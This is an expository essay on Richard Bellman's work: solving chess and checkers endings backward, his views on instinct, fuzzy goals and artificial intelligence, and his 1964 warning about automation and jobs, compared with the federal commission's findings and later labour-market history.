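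The computer can then solve the groups in reverse order, starting from positions with a known result. With no pawns left the game is a draw, and when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes a queen, the outcome is usually obvious. Next, the computer takes a group from which every pawn move and capture leads to a position it has already solved. It marks a position as won for White if White has a move after which every reply leads to another position won for White. Each new mark can make others possible, so the computer repeats the search until it finds no more. After it has found Black's wins in the same way, the remaining positions are draws.

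The Chessprogramming wiki credits this paper with founding retrograde analysis, the method of solving chess endings backward. Bellman's method worked on the machines of the time because it stored one small group of positions at a time, so the wiki's explanation that he saw a computer could store the entire set is slightly misleading.

Bellman thought existing computers could solve the great majority of king-and-pawn endings in chess. He expected computers to manage endings with other pieces within ten years or so, but thought a rigorous treatment of the middle game was "as far away as ever". He was more confident about checkers, which he predicted would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years. His prediction relied partly on the belief that players can tell who is winning once five or more kings are on the board. He conceded that this was not true of some specially composed positions,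 but thought bigger computers would make the assumption unnecessary.

Computers soon made progress on chess endings. Thomas Ströhlein, a German computer scientist, calculated complete tables for several small endings. Haworth (2020) marks the fiftieth anniversary of that work in *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*, which reproduces Bellman's paper as a supplement. By 2012, complete tables covered endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A full game starts with 32 pieces and has more than 10^40 possible positions, so a complete table for it is infeasible.

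Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta solved checkers in 2007, more than thirty years later than Bellman expected. They proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked backward to solve every position with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forward from the opening until they reached those positions. By then, computers had long been able to play chess extremely well without solving it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by looking ahead and estimating the value of positions, an approach much closer to Samuel's than to Bellman's.

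### Instinct and consciousness

In the early 1970s Bellman tried to explain why some abilities that people find easy were so hard to give to machines. He applied the language of dynamic programming to living things in *Hierarchies of Control Processes and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a four-page paper for the Sixth Berkeley Symposium on statistics and probability.

Bellman defined instinct as a policy, an automatic response to a particular signal. Animals need instincts because they may have no time to think in an emergency. When existing responses are not good enough, a species survives by evolving controls that improve on them, and those controls need supervision too. Bellman identified this hierarchy of controls with levels of consciousness. He called the evolution of consciousness "a control process for overriding instinct" in his autobiography, as quoted by Yu.

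Learning also has levels in this scheme, since people learn, learn how to learn, and so on. Bellman insisted that anyone who studies thinking must distinguish its levels and kinds too, and warned that mixing them up leads to paradoxes. He had in mind Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which avoids certain contradictions in logic by forbidding statements that refer to themselves. On this view, "Can computers think?" is too vague to answer yes or no. A machine that updates its estimates is learning at one level, though it may not be learning at the others.

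He then suggested that some human abilities are "higher level instincts". Mathematicians had made little progress with pattern recognition, translation and human communication. If these abilities are instinctive, Bellman argued, they rest on techniques that evolution developed over hundreds of millions of years, not on the mathematics of the past 5,000 years. The brain would contain complex inherited mechanisms for particular tasks, and existing mathematical methods and computers "cannot yet compete" with them.

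Computers can now do all three, using neural networks to recognise faces, translate between languages and hold conversations. Bellman was right that the methods of his time would not be enough for these tasks. Programmers spent decades writing rules for grammar and for the shapes of objects, with limited success. Modern systems instead adjust billions of numbers until their output fits a vast collection of examples. This is a little like the slow trial and error of evolution, and a little like the way Bellman said people learn to recognise problems, which is from examples.

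His explanation has held up less well. The adjustments use calculus and probability, so ordinary mathematics was enough once computers were fast and data was plentiful. A network also needs no inherited mechanism for translation, and people probably do not either, since language is far less than hundreds of millions of years old and anyone who translates has had to learn a second language. The argument is more plausible for vision, which is very old and shared with other animals. But the success of neural networks does not show how the brain does any of these things, and people may still depend on specialised instincts that machines have managed without.

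### Vague goals

In the Berkeley paper Bellman also pointed out that many of the most important control processes have no agreed measure of success, or have too many. He had already met this problem in psychotherapy, where it is hard to measure how well a conversation has gone. In 1963 he and two colleagues wrote about the psychiatric interview as a multistage decision process, in which the therapist chooses what to say next based on the patient's last reply.

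He thought the same was true of society. In a passage that Dreyfus reprints, Bellman wrote that people often asked why mathematics and computers could deal with what he called "the moon boondoggle" but not with meaningful social problems. He answered that "we don't understand cause and effect" in human societies, do not know how to describe them, and cannot even make our objectives reasonably precise.

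Adaptive control helps somewhat with cause and effect, because a controller can learn the consequences of its actions from observation. It cannot learn from observation alone which consequences are better, because every version of the Bellman equation requires a reward or penalty before the calculation can begin.

Bellman responded by working with Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who had introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. An object can belong to a fuzzy set to some degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains it or does not. In 1959, Bellman and Kalaba had referred readers to Zadeh's earlier warning about the difficulties of treating adaptive systems mathematically.

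In *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, Bellman and Zadeh (1970) considered goals and constraints without sharp boundaries, such as the requirement that a cost "should not be substantially higher" than a certain amount. Each option satisfies each requirement to some degree. Their basic method scores each option on the requirement it satisfies least and selects the option with the highest score.

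Suppose the managers of an office want it to be comfortably warm without spending much more than usual on heating. They score each temperature from 0 to 1 on how well it meets each requirement. They give 18 degrees 0.4 for warmth and 1 for spending, 20 degrees 0.8 and 0.7, and 22 degrees 1 and 0.3. The lower score is 0.4 for 18 degrees, 0.7 for 20 and 0.3 for 22, so they should choose 20 degrees, whose lower score is the highest. Bellman and Zadeh extended the method to multistage decision processes, where a planner can again work backward with dynamic programming.

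This makes it possible to calculate with a vague goal, but somebody still has to decide how far each option meets it. If half the staff think 18 degrees is warm and half think it is freezing, the method does not determine whose judgement to use. Many social objectives are unclear because people disagree about what they want. Bellman claimed only that a method for "fuzzy" problems was gradually emerging, and added that "the path is not easy".

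### The 1978 book

Bellman was scornful of the early claims for artificial intelligence. In his autobiography he writes that about twenty years earlier some people had decided to "stake out the field". According to the extracts in Yu, they "proudly planted their flag" and "loudly claimed" to have programs that would think, create, play chess, translate languages and invest in the stock market. Yu, writing in 2024, questions whether Bellman's scorn has held up.

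Bellman (1978) took up the subject in *An introduction to artificial intelligence: Can computers think?*, an illustrated book of 146 pages. He published it five years after his brain tumour, while he was severely disabled.

Readers today are most likely to meet the book through one quotation in a widely used textbook on artificial intelligence. The textbook lists eight definitions of the field, one of which quotes Bellman on "activities that we associate with human thinking", such as decision-making, problem solving and learning. The textbook adds "the automation of" before the quotation, in square brackets, so those words are not Bellman's. The definition does not settle the question in Bellman's subtitle, because a machine could carry out an activity that we associate with thinking, such as long division, and people could still disagree about whether it thinks.

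The textbook sorts the definitions by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether they measure a machine against human beings or against an ideal of rationality. It places Bellman's under "thinking humanly", next to a definition by the philosopher John Haugeland that refers to machines with minds "in the full and literal sense". The quotation's wording justifies this. But most of Bellman's work belongs under "acting rationally", the approach the textbook favours. It defines a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. An agent that follows an optimal policy in Bellman's sense meets this definition whether or not it thinks like a person.

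## What did Bellman fear from automation, and how has the warning held up?

Bellman believed that a computer could take a person's job without thinking like a person. In *On the Explosion of Automation*, a five-page paper he wrote at RAND in February 1964, he warned that many industries that had employed large numbers of people would stop doing so. By automation he meant machines of any kind, not just computers, replacing people at work.

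The paper's first page carries a notice that Bellman's views should not be taken as those of RAND or its sponsors. According to RAND's page for *Science, Technology and the Automation Explosion* (1964), another of his papers on the subject, staff usually wrote such papers in their own time, and the series did not require rigorous peer review.

### The argument of 1964

Bellman thought too many new forces were at work for past trends to be a guide. He disagreed with people who projected economic statistics smoothly into the future, and with those who expected everything to work out after a period of adjustment. He admitted that nobody could say much for certain, but he thought serious and unpleasant consequences were likely, and that this justified taking preventive measures at once.

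Bellman wrote that after fifteen years of industrial research, the best commercial computers had reached about the level of the DC-3, a 1930s propeller airliner, on a scale from the Wright brothers' plane to the jet. Engineers could already build computers a generation better and were designing the generation after that. Many business procedures were still done by hand only because computers were too small or slow, or because mathematicians and engineers did not use them well enough. Bigger and faster machines would get around both problems. The United States still had only about 20,000 computers of any kind in 1963, according to Commentary's *Automation and the State*.

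Bellman expected automation to reach much further up the white-collar scale than people liked to think, which would make both unemployment and retraining harder to deal with. He thought much of the middle class was complacent because it saw automation as a problem for factory workers. But a good deal of office work consisted of shuffling paper and making "low-level" decisions, which a computer could do faster and more accurately. A clerk who reorders an item whenever fewer than fifty are left, for example, is following a policy in the sense of dynamic programming, and a computer can follow the same rule.

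More people were also able to automate work. Few had experience with large computers ten years earlier, but by 1964 thousands knew how to use them for automation, and Bellman counted hundreds "whose jobs depend upon thinking up ways of removing other people from jobs". He meant his own profession, the experts in operations research and related fields. Small consulting firms that had depended on military contracts were looking for civilian customers as those contracts ended. Automation had also become fashionable, and companies did not want to seem old-fashioned.

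Bellman thought the situation would be just as serious without computers. If razor blades lasted ten times as long and nylon stockings lasted for years, factories would need fewer workers to make replacements. American companies had held back some improvements of this kind, but foreign competition would not let them do so forever. Many other jobs dated from the war or from the defence industry that followed it, when employers had given little thought to cost, and ordinary efficiency methods could remove a sizeable share of these jobs.

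He concluded that together these forces produced "an acceleration of acceleration". If machines replace 100 workers in the first year, 200 in the second, 300 in the third and 400 in the fourth, automation is accelerating at a steady rate. If they replace 100, 200, 400 and 700, the acceleration is itself growing, because each increase is larger than the last.

The paper contains no statistics to support this, and Bellman did not estimate how many jobs would disappear or by when. By contrast, the economist Theobald (1968), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, reported that "some authorities", whom he did not name, thought conventional work might need only 10 percent or even 2 percent of the labour force. Time's *The Futurists* mentioned an estimate that only 10 percent of the population would be working.

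### Retraining for personal services

Bellman wanted the country to train people for other occupations, particularly "personal services of one human being for another". He had "every confidence" that society could make the change with time and thought, but he did not believe the process would take care of itself. RAND's abstract of *Science, Technology and the Automation Explosion* gives the same advice and adds "certain professional services" to the occupations. He returned to the subject the next year in *Automation, jobs and the golden rule* (1965).

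His proposals were modest by the standards of the time. On 22 March 1964, a few weeks after his first paper, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent an open letter to President Lyndon Johnson warning of "unprecedented economic and social disorder". The committee's members, mostly left-wing intellectuals and activists, believed machines would soon produce enough for everyone. They wanted the government to guarantee every family an income, whether or not anyone in it worked. Bellman assumed people would keep earning a living, but in different jobs.

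Bellman opened *On the Explosion of Automation* by mentioning the political and psychological effects of automation on a "capitalistic and democratic society", but then wrote only about employment. He did not discuss who should receive the wealth that machines produced or what people would do with more leisure. The question of leisure worried the sociologist David Riesman so much that he proposed a federal Office of Recreation.

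The paper also does not mention machines acting against human control. In Bellman's account, managers and consultants decide to automate, and the machines follow instructions. Others did have such fears. Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage* describes a belief that machines would one day "run governments, and even rule men". In *The Statues of Daedalus*, Harrington (1965) worried about a "dictatorship of the programmers", in which a few people would rule by choosing what the machines decided.

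### The commission's reply

In August 1964, Congress responded to the alarm by setting up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its fourteen members included trade union leaders, business executives and the economist Robert Solow. Their 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, rejected the view that the country was about to produce so much that paid work would become obsolete. It also rejected the complacent view that technology caused no serious problems.

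The commission looked for evidence of a revolution by examining output per hour of work, which should rise quickly if machines are rapidly replacing people. In the private economy, it had risen by about 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Without agriculture, the later figure was only 2.5 percent. Technology was advancing faster than before, but the commission found no sharp break and did not expect one in the next decade. These findings are hard to reconcile with an acceleration that was itself growing.

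New inventions also took a long time to spread. According to studies for the commission, it might take 14 years for a major discovery to reach its first commercial use and another five for it to have a large effect on the economy. The commission cited the DC-3, which was still flying 30 years after its introduction, as an example of slow change. Bellman had used the same aircraft to show how much better computers would become, but he said little about how long businesses keep their old equipment.

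The commission blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand. If output per hour rises by 2.8 percent a year and the labour force grows by 1.9 percent, the economy must grow by about 4.7 percent a year to keep everyone employed, or about 4.3 percent if working hours fall by 0.4 percent a year. Between 1953 and 1960 the economy grew by only 2.4 percent a year, and unemployment rose. After 1960 growth averaged slightly more than 4.5 percent, and by the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen from 5.6 to 4.1 percent. The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", as long as the government keeps demand growing.

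Bellman counted the jobs that longer-lasting razor blades would destroy. A serious objection was that people who buy fewer blades have money left to spend on other things, which somebody has to make or do. The objection depends on people continuing to want more. The economist Robert Heilbroner doubted that they would, and predicted a ceiling on demand unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, answered that people could think of reasonable ways to spend the money "without vomiting", in an exchange recounted in Akst (2013), *Automation Anxiety*.

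Bellman scorned the early claims about thinking machines, yet feared what ordinary computers would do to jobs. Simon believed that computers could become thinking machines, but did not expect them to cause mass unemployment. He reasoned that employers would use machines where their advantage over people was greatest. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, an office would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

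Daniel Bell, a sociologist on the commission, made the case against alarm in *The Bogey of Automation*, an essay in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He cited a Labor Department study of the 36 largest industries, which found that 16 had no prospect of using computers over the next decade and another six would use them only in their offices. Bell found this reassuring, although Bellman thought people were too complacent about office work. Better evidence came from a survey of 1.3 million federal employees, which found that computers had displaced only 1,628 of them over three years. No more than 2 percent of those displaced had lost their jobs, but the federal government was expanding, as Bell acknowledged, so it had other work to give them.

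Donald Michael, who had written a widely read pamphlet on computers and work, replied in The New York Review of Books that national averages hide early effects. He quoted Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz's remark that a man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a deep freezer is comfortable on average. Michael added that organisations had spent ten years learning to use computers and would now use them better, much as Bellman had argued.

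Averages can hide heavy job losses in one industry, as the commission's own figures for farming show. Output per hour on farms grew by 5.7 percent a year after the war while production grew by only 1.4 percent, and the number of people working on farms fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Many of those who left went from rural poverty to urban poverty. Besides retraining, the commission therefore recommended measures such as a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could not find other work. Five members still thought the report lacked urgency.

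### Jobs after 1964

The explosion did not come when Bellman expected. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) recounts that unemployment fell to 3.4 percent during the Vietnam War and the debate suddenly ended. Companies were also slower to automate than he had thought. General Motors installed the first industrial robot, the Unimate, in 1961 to lift red-hot door handles out of a casting machine. Few manufacturers followed, because labour was plentiful and the robots were expensive and unproven. Jobs did not run out over the longer term either. About 70 million Americans were employed in 1964, and more than twice as many were in early 2020, when unemployment was 3.6 percent.

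Bellman was closer to the truth about which jobs would disappear. According to Akst, the United States lost 36 percent of its manufacturing jobs, or 6.3 million, between January 1990 and January 2010. Imports caused some of these losses, and economists have had trouble separating the effects of trade from those of technology. Many of the men who lost factory jobs never worked again. From 1969 to 2009, the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent after inflation, and by 66 percent for those who had not finished high school.

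Routine office work disappeared too. The economist John Cochrane (2017) recalls the typing pools of the 1950s and 1960s, where many of the women spent their days retyping documents to make copies. Photocopiers, word processors and personal computers ended this work, and machines also replaced roomfuls of women who added up accounts or connected telephone calls. Yet office employment as a whole did not collapse. The consulting firm McKinsey, cited by The American Interest, estimates that the personal computer created 16 million more jobs than it destroyed in its first four decades. Most were outside the technology industry, including jobs for financial analysts and call-centre staff.

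Bellman was also right about personal services, though the shift had begun before he wrote. Harrington reported that goods-producing industries lost 300,000 jobs between 1957 and 1963, while hospitals, private schools and other personal services were adding about 250,000 a year. Later growth did not always bring work that requires retraining. The economist David Autor, cited by Akst, describes an hourglass-shaped job market that has grown at the top, in finance for example, and at the bottom, in food service, while the middle has shrunk.

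The damage from automation became clearer after the recession of 1973–74, when workers in the middle of the pay scale began to fall behind. By then, as The American Interest points out, the public had lost interest in the subject, and politicians found it easier to blame Japan for lost factory jobs. The country had largely let automation proceed without intervention, which Bellman had warned against.

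His prediction about higher-level white-collar jobs took longest to test. Akst noted in 2013 that software was starting to do some of the work of tax preparers and teachers, and to threaten the jobs of some lawyers and professors. AI systems can now do far more of this work. Bellman wrongly assumed in 1964 that employers would replace people almost as soon as the machines were good enough.
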